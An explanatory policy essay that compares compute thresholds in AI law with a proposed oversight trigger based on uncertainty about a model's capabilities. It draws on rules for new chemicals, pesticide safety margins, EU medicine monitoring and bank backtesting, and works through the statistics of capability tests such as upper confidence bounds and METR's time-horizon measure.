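# Oversight duties triggered by uncertainty about what an AI model can do

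## Why laws use a model's size, and what a rule based on uncertainty would change

A large AI model learns its abilities from an enormous body of text and then from rounds of practice on tasks. Because nobody programs those abilities one by one, the developer (the company that trains the model) tests it afterwards to find out what it can do, but the tests don't reveal everything. Governments want extra oversight for the few models that might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, so a law requiring that oversight needs a way to distinguish those models from the many thousands of others.

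Laws on advanced AI mostly use a model's size to decide when oversight duties begin. They set a compute threshold, and a duty applies once the number of computing operations used in training passes it. Under an uncertainty trigger, a duty would begin when uncertainty about a model's capabilities, measured in a specified way, passes a set level. A model would come under oversight because its testers could not say with enough confidence what it can do, regardless of how much computing went into training it.

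### How a compute threshold works

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model by repeated arithmetic, and an operation is one step of that arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The count is a total over the whole of training and doesn't depend on how fast the chips run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would keep roughly a thousand such chips busy for a year, and 10^26 would keep roughly ten thousand busy for the same time.

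The European Union's AI Act uses the lower of those two figures. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the company behind it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 and puts its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Later amendments brought its definitions close to California's, so its threshold is now also 10^26 operations. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to the American Enterprise Institute's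 survey of the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office.

Heim and Koessler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that computing power suits this job better than any other available measure. Counting it costs little, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it before release, so a duty can begin before anyone has used the model. The companies that rent out the chips can confirm the usage without revealing the developer's secrets. The count also rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it leaves out small firms. The rule is hard to evade because a developer who trains with less computing ordinarily gets a weaker and so less dangerous model. That last argument depends on scaling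 laws, the regular statistical relation between the computing spent on training and the errors a model makes in predicting text.

They propose using the count only as a first filter, a smaller role than some critics suppose. It picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then determine which safeguards they need. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after California's governor questioned such thresholds, argues that without a filter, thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk would have to undergo slow and expensive danger tests, which only the largest companies could afford.

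### Where the count and the ability come apart

The argument about cheating depends on a condition that Heim and Koessler state themselves. Less computing means less ability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but architectures and algorithms have changed.

The clearest evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay on how companies might slow the most advanced AI together. It disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Outside estimates had been far higher (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figure apparently includes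 the later stages of training, according to a forum post that relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

If so, most of a leading developer's models for the year fall below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, and judged by compute alone, these models would not need one. Some models may be exceptions, and a commenter in the same forum thread guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 should cover more of the developer's models, but it is unclear how many more, because Anthropic describes many cases as "considerably less" than 10^26, which could be above or below 10^25.

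One answer is for lawmakers to keep the method but lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler foresaw the need for this, since better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing. But the threshold would have to fall quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article published by the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 2^4, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. Lowering the threshold would also cover smaller firms. When a draft federal bill proposed 10^25 this autumn, the investor David Sacks objected in a post that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety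 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Some gains in ability barely register in the count. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. Drawing on studies from 2023, Heim and Koessler estimate that such later work can improve a model by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, usually at around 1% of the cost of the main run. The 1% figure is out of date because developers now do reinforcement learning on a far larger scale, but later training still improves models. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining), but according to Radar Digital they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

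Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability. The computing originally used to develop that ability counts only toward the stronger model's total. The EU does count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, so its totals include a little of this missing computing.

Computing at the time of use also affects what a model can do. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers automatically. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The user's bill rises fiftyfold, but the count of training operations stays the same. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that repeated sampling and longer chains of reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 operations do what would otherwise take 10^26. That hundredfold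 saving is an illustration, not a measurement. Ansari also compared the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and none of them attaches any duty to computing at the time of use.

Ansari would still keep thresholds as a pre-screen, which is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted. The remaining dispute is over how much the thresholds let through, and they have a further weakness here. Even a correct count of training operations predicts a model's average error much better than it predicts any particular skill. The Institute for Law & AI's article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that this is the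 right way to score many dangers. Either way, someone who knew only the size of the next model could not have predicted whether it would be able to do arithmetic.

### What tests can establish

So the work falls to tests, and four ideas are needed to follow what the testers do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, a well-known older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI.

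Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. A recorded score always depends on both the model and what the testers did to help it, which is how the same model could have both the 5% and the 92% scores above.

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably consistent with the results. The method used to calculate a 95% interval captures the true value in 95 cases out of 100. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the index, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends 4.4 points above the score and 2.5 points below it, and the upper end matters most to someone worried about danger. The same reasoning applies when a model fails every attempt at a test. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, a true success rate of nearly 14% is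 still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the highest compatible rate is about 3%.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers set many of these thresholds themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes one from Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met when it sees or expects overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the speed-up.

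### What an uncertainty trigger would do

An uncertainty trigger has three parts: a measure of uncertainty, a threshold, and a duty that applies when the measure reaches the threshold. In an invented example, the measure is the highest success rate on a dangerous laboratory task that is consistent with the test results at 95% confidence, and the threshold is 5%. The duty is to guard the model against theft to a stated standard until further testing brings the measure below 5%. A model that has failed 20 times out of 20 comes under the duty, because its success rate could still be as high as 14%. If it then failed another 39 times, the duty would end without any change in the model, because 59 failures in a row are just enough evidence to bring the figure below 5%.

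An uncertainty trigger reverses the usual burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, missing evidence favours the developer because safeguards wait until someone has shown that the model has the ability. Under an uncertainty trigger, safeguards apply first and stay until there is enough evidence to lift them. Heim and Koessler accept a similar arrangement, in which a compute threshold triggers precautionary measures that the developer can drop later if they prove unnecessary. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 already tries to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose more evidence, whereas an uncertainty trigger would require safeguards when evidence is lacking.

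Great ability and poor understanding can come together or apart:

- **Very capable, well understood.** Advanced models can break into software. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, and after that nobody needs another test to learn whether they can.
- **Very capable, poorly understood.** The same generation of models speeds up AI research, by an amount that is hard to pin down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the question inside Anthropic with unusually deep access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers wrote that they and Anthropic's own staff remained significantly uncertain.
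- **Weak, well understood.** The small early versions of GPT-3 could not do arithmetic, and anyone could mark the sums.
- **Weak, poorly understood.** Imagine a small model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned on chemistry papers and put online untested. It is probably harmless, but nobody has looked.

An uncertainty trigger would apply to the research speed-up but not to the hacking, which is dangerous but thoroughly documented, so it cannot replace capability thresholds. It would also apply to the hobbyist's model, which is a more awkward result. Nothing is known about what an untested model can do, so a rule based only on uncertainty would impose a duty on every untested small model in the world. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter must be easy to measure, and early. That rules out capability tests, and it rules out most measures of uncertainty for the same reason, because someone has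 to test a model to find out how much the tests leave open. An uncertainty trigger therefore probably needs a cruder rule to decide first which models get tested. That rule may well be a count of operations, with a lower threshold than today's.

### Four ways of not knowing

"Uncertainty" covers several conditions with different remedies, and a measure built for one can be blind to the rest.

The simplest source of uncertainty is too few test runs. Models answer with some randomness and benchmarks contain a limited number of tasks, so a short test leaves a wide confidence interval. More runs narrow the interval, which means spending more money and time can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

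More runs don't correct for weak elicitation. If the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools, a thousand repetitions will narrow the confidence interval around its score under those conditions, but they won't show what a determined user could get from it. A low score obtained this way is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a reader who takes it for an upper bound will be falsely reassured.

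A test can also measure something other than the danger. A model may answer multiple-choice questions on virology very well, but the worry is whether it can guide an untrained person through weeks of laboratory work. A high score does not prove that it can, and a low score does not rule it out, since the person may need kinds of help the questions don't cover. Even perfect elicitation and unlimited runs would not narrow this gap between the test and the danger, and its size can't be calculated from the scores.

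Lastly, competent evaluators may read the same evidence differently. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its speed-up threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, compared METR's public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Cotra had less evidence to work from, because Anthropic had removed a majority of what METR found most informative to keep it from competitors. Yet METR, which saw the removed material, reported that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations". Fuller access would have narrowed the disagreement but might not have ended it.

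The intervals usually reported with benchmark scores reflect little beyond the first of these conditions, the shortage of runs. A law that used the width of such an interval to measure uncertainty would miss most of what evaluators don't know, so it makes sense to consider several measures. The five main candidates are test results that cannot rule out a capability, benchmark scores that jump away from their expected trend, the gap between a recorded score and the best score the model could be made to reach, disagreement between evaluators, and the error in predictions made before testing.

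### Three questions for any measure

Each candidate has to face the same three questions, and it helps to see first how the count of operations fares.

Computing power can be defined as a number, but there is no agreed standard for measuring it. The EU includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They thought the exact method mattered little as long as training runs were growing about fourfold a year, because any frontier model would soon be far above the threshold. Leading models are now below 10^26 operations, so the choice of method could decide whether a law applies.

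Outsiders can use chip owners' records to check how much computing a developer used, without relying on the developer's word. No third party holds similar records for measures of uncertainty, which come from tests. To confirm those measures, an outside evaluator (a government institute, non-profit or firm that tests a model it did not build) needs access to the model and often to the developer's own results.

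A developer can get under a compute threshold by training a weaker model, which is harmless, or by moving its effort into things the count misses. If the threshold were based on uncertainty, the easiest way to get under it would sometimes be what a regulator wants, because more and better testing reduces uncertainty. But a developer could also choose an undemanding test, make little effort to elicit the model's best performance, run the test ten thousand times and report a very narrow interval around a low score.

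## Duties triggered by missing knowledge in chemicals, medicines and banking

Several bodies of law outside AI already impose duties when information is missing. US regulators must restrict a new chemical when they have too little information to evaluate it, and they must widen the safety margin for a pesticide unless reliable data show that a smaller margin is safe for children. In Europe, medicines with a short record carry a black triangle on their leaflets. Banks must hold more capital when their forecasts of their own losses fail too often, or when they trade assets with too few observed prices. The banking rules come closest to quantifying missing knowledge, and they also provide the best evidence of how companies respond.

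### New chemicals

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act then requires the agency to make a finding. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production straight away. If the EPA finds that the chemical does present such a risk, the agency must act against it. The EPA can also find that the information it has is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects on health and the environment.

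That finding alone requires the EPA to issue an order that bans or limits the making, sale, use or disposal of the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. The agency may not take costs into account. The company can produce the chemical while it gathers the missing information, but only within the limits of the order. The agency can extend its review by up to 90 days. If it still misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company can't go ahead without a finding.

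The information is difficult to get. A company must hand over the relevant data it holds and describe anything else it knows or could reasonably find out, but the notice doesn't require new tests. A company that has never studied its chemical therefore has little to submit. Whether that hurts the company depends on how strict the order is, since testing might cost more than a mild restriction. Another section of the U.S. Code lets the EPA order tests that it needs to review a notice, but the agency must know enough about the chemical to explain what information is missing. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, explained that the EPA must first write a statement that identifies the need for the new information and describes how the information already available informs its decision.

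This rule is probably the closest existing one to an uncertainty trigger, although it has no numerical threshold. Officials decide case by case what counts as insufficient information, which makes the rule flexible but hard to audit. The extra finding is the part worth copying for AI. An evaluator who could not tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could formally report that, and the developer would work under limits until someone settled the question. This would be harder than with chemicals, because a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools during the review, while a chemical's composition stays the same.

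### The tenfold margin for children

The EPA also sets the highest amount of each pesticide that may remain on food. Toxicologists usually start from a dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals and divide it by safety factors, one for the difference between animals and people and one for the differences among people. According to CropLife America, the pesticide makers' trade group, risk assessments generally used two tenfold factors before 1996, and the Food Quality Protection Act of that year added a third to protect infants and children. If the animals showed no visible harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the two older factors reduce the dose to 1 milligram, and the children's factor reduces it to 0.1.

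The U.S. Code gives two reasons for the extra factor: harm that a pesticide might do before or after birth, and the "completeness of the data". The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children. The rule covers threshold effects, which are harms that don't occur below a certain level of exposure. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains that, in practice, ordinary uncertainty factors often deal with gaps in the toxicity data first, and the children's factor addresses any remaining concerns.

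Courts have enforced this default. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the EPA in 2006 to withdraw its approvals of the insecticide dichlorvos, and the agency refused. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), the court threw out part of the refusal because the agency had not explained why it left out the tenfold factor for certain kinds of exposure. The ruling is good evidence that a regulator can't drop the margin without explaining why. It provides little evidence about whether the margin produces better data, though manufacturers have a clear incentive to supply it, since convincing studies could win them a limit up to ten times higher. The EPA has reconsidered the factor for a whole family of insecticides, as its *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids* records.

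Regulators could easily apply the same burden of proof to AI, but not the same arithmetic. Dividing a dose by ten makes sense because doses start from zero and toxicologists have found one that seems harmless. A capability index has neither a true zero nor a score found to be apparently harmless, so a tenth of a score of 150 means nothing. A regulator could instead add a fixed number of points to a model's measured score and treat the model as that capable until reliable evidence justified a smaller addition. Someone would have to choose that number without long practice to guide them.

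### The black triangle

Clinical trials involve limited numbers of patients, so European regulators often approve a medicine before anyone knows its rarer side effects. The EU therefore keeps a list of medicines under additional monitoring. According to the European Commission's *National and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019), a medicine goes on the list if it contains an active substance that was not in any medicine authorised in the EU on 1 January 2011. So does any biological medicine (one made from living organisms) approved after that date. In 2012 lawmakers added medicines approved conditionally or under exceptional circumstances, and those whose makers must run a further safety study or keep stricter records of side effects.

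Being on the list has modest consequences. The medicine's leaflet shows an inverted black triangle and asks readers to report any side effects. A medicine listed only because it is new comes off after five years, and the others come off once their makers have met the conditions. The European Medicines Agency updates its *List of medicines under additional monitoring* every month. The cancer drug Brukinsa recently left the list after its five years, and Vijoice joined because it has only a conditional approval.

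The triangle may not have produced better data. The agency compared side-effect reports for 11 medicines in the 12 months before and after they were added to the list. Among the five with a new active substance, growth in reports sped up significantly for two. Among the six listed because of a required safety study, it sped up for none and slowed for three. Eleven medicines are too few to support a firm conclusion, and European regulators doubted that even a larger study could separate the triangle's effect from other influences on reporting.

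The way the list grew also weakened it. It had 105 medicines in April 2013 and 2,099 in December 2016, 88% of them listed because of required safety studies. When regulators ordered such a study for an old substance, many established products containing it went on the list together. Other products with the same substance stayed off, and some patients wrongly took them to be safer. According to the Belgian regulator FAMHP, the triangle marks a medicine with less information behind it and doesn't mean the medicine is unsafe. Only 36% of the 2,918 people who answered a 2017 survey showed an acceptable understanding of the triangle, and one national authority saw signs that some patients might avoid medicines that carry it.

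The European rule puts medicines with new substances on the list because the substances are new, without measuring how much is unknown about them, and anyone can check whether a substance is new. A comparable AI rule might cover any model built with an architecture or training method that no earlier model used. Officials could apply the rule before anyone ran a test, but developers would argue about what counts as new, which is harder to settle for a training method than for a molecule.

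### The traffic-light test for banks

Large banks trade bonds, shares and currencies, and regulators require them to hold capital against possible losses. A bank may use its own statistical model to calculate how much. Because a model that understates risk saves the bank money, supervisors compare its forecasts with actual results, a procedure called backtesting. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the standards, which countries write into their own law. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* dates from 1996, and the current version works in much the same way.

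Each day the model estimates value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If Tuesday's estimate is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, Tuesday is an exception. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* has banks count exceptions over the past 250 trading days twice, once using actual losses and once using the losses they would have made if nobody had traded during the day. The larger count applies. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce one of the figures.

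A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average, but the count varies by chance. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a sound model has a 10.8% chance of reaching five or more, when penalties begin. Supervisors multiply the capital figure from the bank's model by at least 1.5, and the multiplier rises with the count. The committee now calls the middle zone amber, though many writers still call it yellow.

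| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital | Chance that a sound model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | None | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 | 17% | 4.1% |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% | Under 0.1% |

In the red zone supervisors raise the multiplier automatically, or they can forbid the bank to use the model.

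The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. If losses exceed a faulty model's forecasts on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 43.9% chance of having four exceptions or fewer and staying in the green zone. Lowering the limit would catch more faulty models but would also penalise more sound ones. If a single exception were enough for rejection, supervisors would reject 91.9% of sound models. The committee concluded that no single limit kept both kinds of error low, so it made the supervisory response stronger as the number of exceptions increases. In the yellow zone, supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act.

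### How banks responded

A bank that under-reports its risk can hold less capital immediately, while the penalty comes later and may never come if markets stay calm. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng tested whether banks exploit this in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (2017). They used 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, a sound model should average 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

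A crisis could produce that pattern without any cheating, so the researchers looked at which banks had exceptions and when. A bank's exceptions rose by 1.17 in the quarter after its equity capital fell by one standard deviation (roughly, an ordinary-sized swing). That rise is more than double the overall average of 0.54, and it came when the bank had most to gain from a low figure. The researchers also found that banks just above the line between green and yellow had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank in the yellow zone already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less reason to avoid another exception. The inference depends on model quality not changing sharply between a fourth exception and a fifth, which seems reasonable. But bad days come in runs, and a bank that has just crossed the line may be in the middle of one. The researchers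 report that their results hold in tests that account for earlier exceptions.

A later paper, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), suggests how banks do it. It found that banks with less capital tend to choose less conservative methods of calculation. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower risk to the regulator but took more actual risk. Each choice may be permissible on its own, so an auditor who checks only whether a bank followed its stated method would miss the problem.

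*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that large American banks' loss forecasts were too cautious before and after the crisis. It also found that exceptions, the days when losses were larger than forecast, were excessive and clustered during the crisis. Overly cautious forecasts pass the traffic-light test easily because supervisors count only exceptions. A clean record may therefore be weak evidence that a bank understands its risks. UBS had no exceptions from 1998 until a quarter in which it had 16, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. The trade-press article *Exceptions to the rule* observes that exceptions did not help predict which banks would fail in the crisis.

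For AI, the main obstacle is having too few results. A bank gets 250 a year, while a developer releasing five models a year would need 50 years to collect as many. Suppose a developer predicts a range for each model's ability. If its ranges are right 99% of the time, it has a 95% chance of having no misses in five releases. If they are right only 95% of the time, the chance is still 77%, so a year without a miss hardly distinguishes the two. Forecasting many test scores for each model would give more results, but they would not be independent, since one unexpected ability can raise many scores at once. Banks also see their losses the next day, whereas a model's ability may go undiscovered for months.

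Other features of the test would transfer well to AI. The test counts a missing figure as a failure, so a bank gains nothing by not measuring. An AI regulator could treat a skipped test the same way. The committee also published a table of the test's error rates, so a bank can see how often the rule will penalise it unfairly. Any uncertainty trigger that includes a number should come with a similar table.

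### Assets with too few prices

Backtesting reveals a bad forecast only after the event. A separate Basel rule covers cases where a bank lacks the data to forecast well. A bank's model contains many risk factors, which are the rates and prices that affect the value of its holdings. The chapter on model requirements in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets a bank include a risk factor in its main model only if it can find enough real prices for that factor. The bank needs either at least 24 prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 in the past 12 months. Only one price a day counts towards these totals.

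A small company's bond that trades once a month fails the test for sufficient price data because it has only 12 prices a year. A bond that trades on 30 days, all in spring, also fails because it goes more than 90 days without a price. When a risk factor fails, the bank must calculate separate capital for it from a stress scenario, an estimate of the loss in very bad conditions that must be at least as prudent as the main model. If the supervisor doesn't accept the bank's scenario, the Basel Committee requires the bank to assume the maximum possible loss.

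Uncertainty triggers this charge, which depends on how much evidence exists and applies even if the bond turns out to be safe. The committee counts a price as real only if it comes from an actual trade or from a committed quote, meaning an offer that binds the party making it. Banks may use prices collected by a data vendor only if the vendor undergoes an audit that supervisors can read. An AI rule could similarly count only test results that an outside evaluator can confirm.

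Banks can still improve their count by grouping similar factors, such as bonds due in two years and in three, so that a price for one counts toward the whole group. To limit this, the committee requires banks that define their own groups to use the same groups in another test, which compares the profits and losses from the bank's risk model with those from its trading systems. Broad groups make prices easier to find but make that comparison harder to pass. Pairing tests so that gaming one hurts the result on the other may be the most useful idea here for AI.

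It is unclear whether the price rule has improved banks' data, partly because governments keep delaying and softening it. The committee's 2016 version allowed no gap of more than a month between prices, according to Clarus' *FRTB Risk Factor Eligibility Test (RFET)*. The European Commission postponed the wider package of trading rules twice, eventually to January 2027. In June 2026 it adopted three years of temporary relief, starting then unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (European Commission announcement). In slides on the draft relief, the consultancy iason (2026) calls the price rule a major constraint on banks' use of their own models and describes a cut in the data it requires. The draft also reduced the profit comparison to a monitoring tool with no direct effect on capital, which would remove much of the penalty for grouping factors too broadly.

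Many banks have responded by giving up their own models for the standardised approach, a formula that regulators wrote. The Canadian bank BMO and the Swiss bank UBS both chose it (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). The June relief has changed few minds in Europe (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*), and risk managers expect a further reform to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The price rule is only one of several burdens on those models, so it doesn't fully explain why banks gave them up. But a bank that finds the evidence too expensive can fall back on a standard set of requirements. AI law has no equivalent yet, so a regulator whose demands for evidence proved too costly would have to choose between blocking the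 AI model and excusing the developer from those demands.

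## Tests that can no longer rule a capability out

Two AI companies have tightened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, the third of its "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic reserved that level for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could not clearly rule it out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore strengthened its defences against theft of the model and added filters to block help with such weapons.

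Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, about 1.7 times as much. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 and that Sonnet 4 did not. The trial couldn't settle this, because writing a plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon, and Anthropic based its decision on many tests considered together.

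OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and runs code on its own. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could give that help, and it called the decision precautionary. Its tests included questions on virology and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, but the answers couldn't show whether a novice would succeed at the laboratory work.

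Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to show that a model fell short of the threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. The July 2026 version requires less than proof in at least one area, since its threshold for AI research requires only that AI plausibly explains the speed-up. OpenAI's framework left the judgement to an internal safety group. Neither of the 2025 decisions included a number for how confident the company had to be. That may be tolerable in a voluntary policy, but a regulator checking the decision or a court reviewing it needs the number.

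### The upper-bound rule

"Cannot rule out" can be defined statistically, so that a duty begins when the upper confidence bound on a model's ability reaches the capability threshold. This bound is the highest ability still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence level.

The simplest case is a model that has failed all 30 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, because at any higher rate 30 straight failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a close approximation, in this case 10%. With one success in the 30 attempts, the bound would be about 15%.

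A law that uses a 95% confidence level would have to specify whether it means a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval. An ordinary 95% interval is two-sided and leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% bound. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the upper end for its success rate is 11.6%, while the one-sided 95% bound is below 10%. With a threshold of 10%, the model would pass only under the one-sided bound.

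It would also need a table of errors, like the one the Basel Committee published for banks. The table below uses a 10% threshold for the success rate and a one-sided 95% confidence bound. A model is exempt from the duty only if it has no successes in 30 attempts, or at most 21 in 300.

| True success rate | Chance of coming under the duty after 30 attempts | After 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | Almost none |
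| 2% | 45% | Almost none |
| 5% | 79% | About 5% |
| 10% | 96% | 95% |

A model right at the threshold avoids the duty about one time in twenty, however long the test, because the confidence level fixes that error rate in advance. Longer tests help the developers of safer models. A model with a true success rate of 5% would probably come under the duty after 30 attempts but probably not after 300.

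The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and for AI models they often aren't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at results from METR, which runs each model several times on each of its software tasks. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model tends to be either able or unable to do a task, so running it again adds little information.

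Repeated attempts at a task are good evidence about that task, but they can be much weaker evidence about a whole kind of task. Suppose the 30 failures came from five tasks that the model tried six times each. If repeats of a task always turned out the same way, the evaluator would have only five pieces of evidence, and the upper bound on the model's success rate for tasks of that kind would be 45%. So a law should require evaluators to count tasks as well as attempts. Otherwise, an evaluator could get a reassuring bound by repeating the same few tests.

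The rule also needs a threshold in the same units as the test. "Materially help a novice" has no units, so both companies relied on judgement. It is therefore best to try the rule on a measure with a unit and a published interval, even though that measure concerns software work rather than pathogens.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. It describes how hard a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

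METR's suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to very long times than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

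A model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success p is one half, whatever β is. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is roughly the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 33% chance of success on a 40-hour task. The chance is at least 80% only for tasks of about 71 minutes or less. A legislator who set the danger line at the 50% horizon would also be choosing a level of reliability, and one success in three may be enough for an attacker who can check the result and try again.

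A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-copies, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

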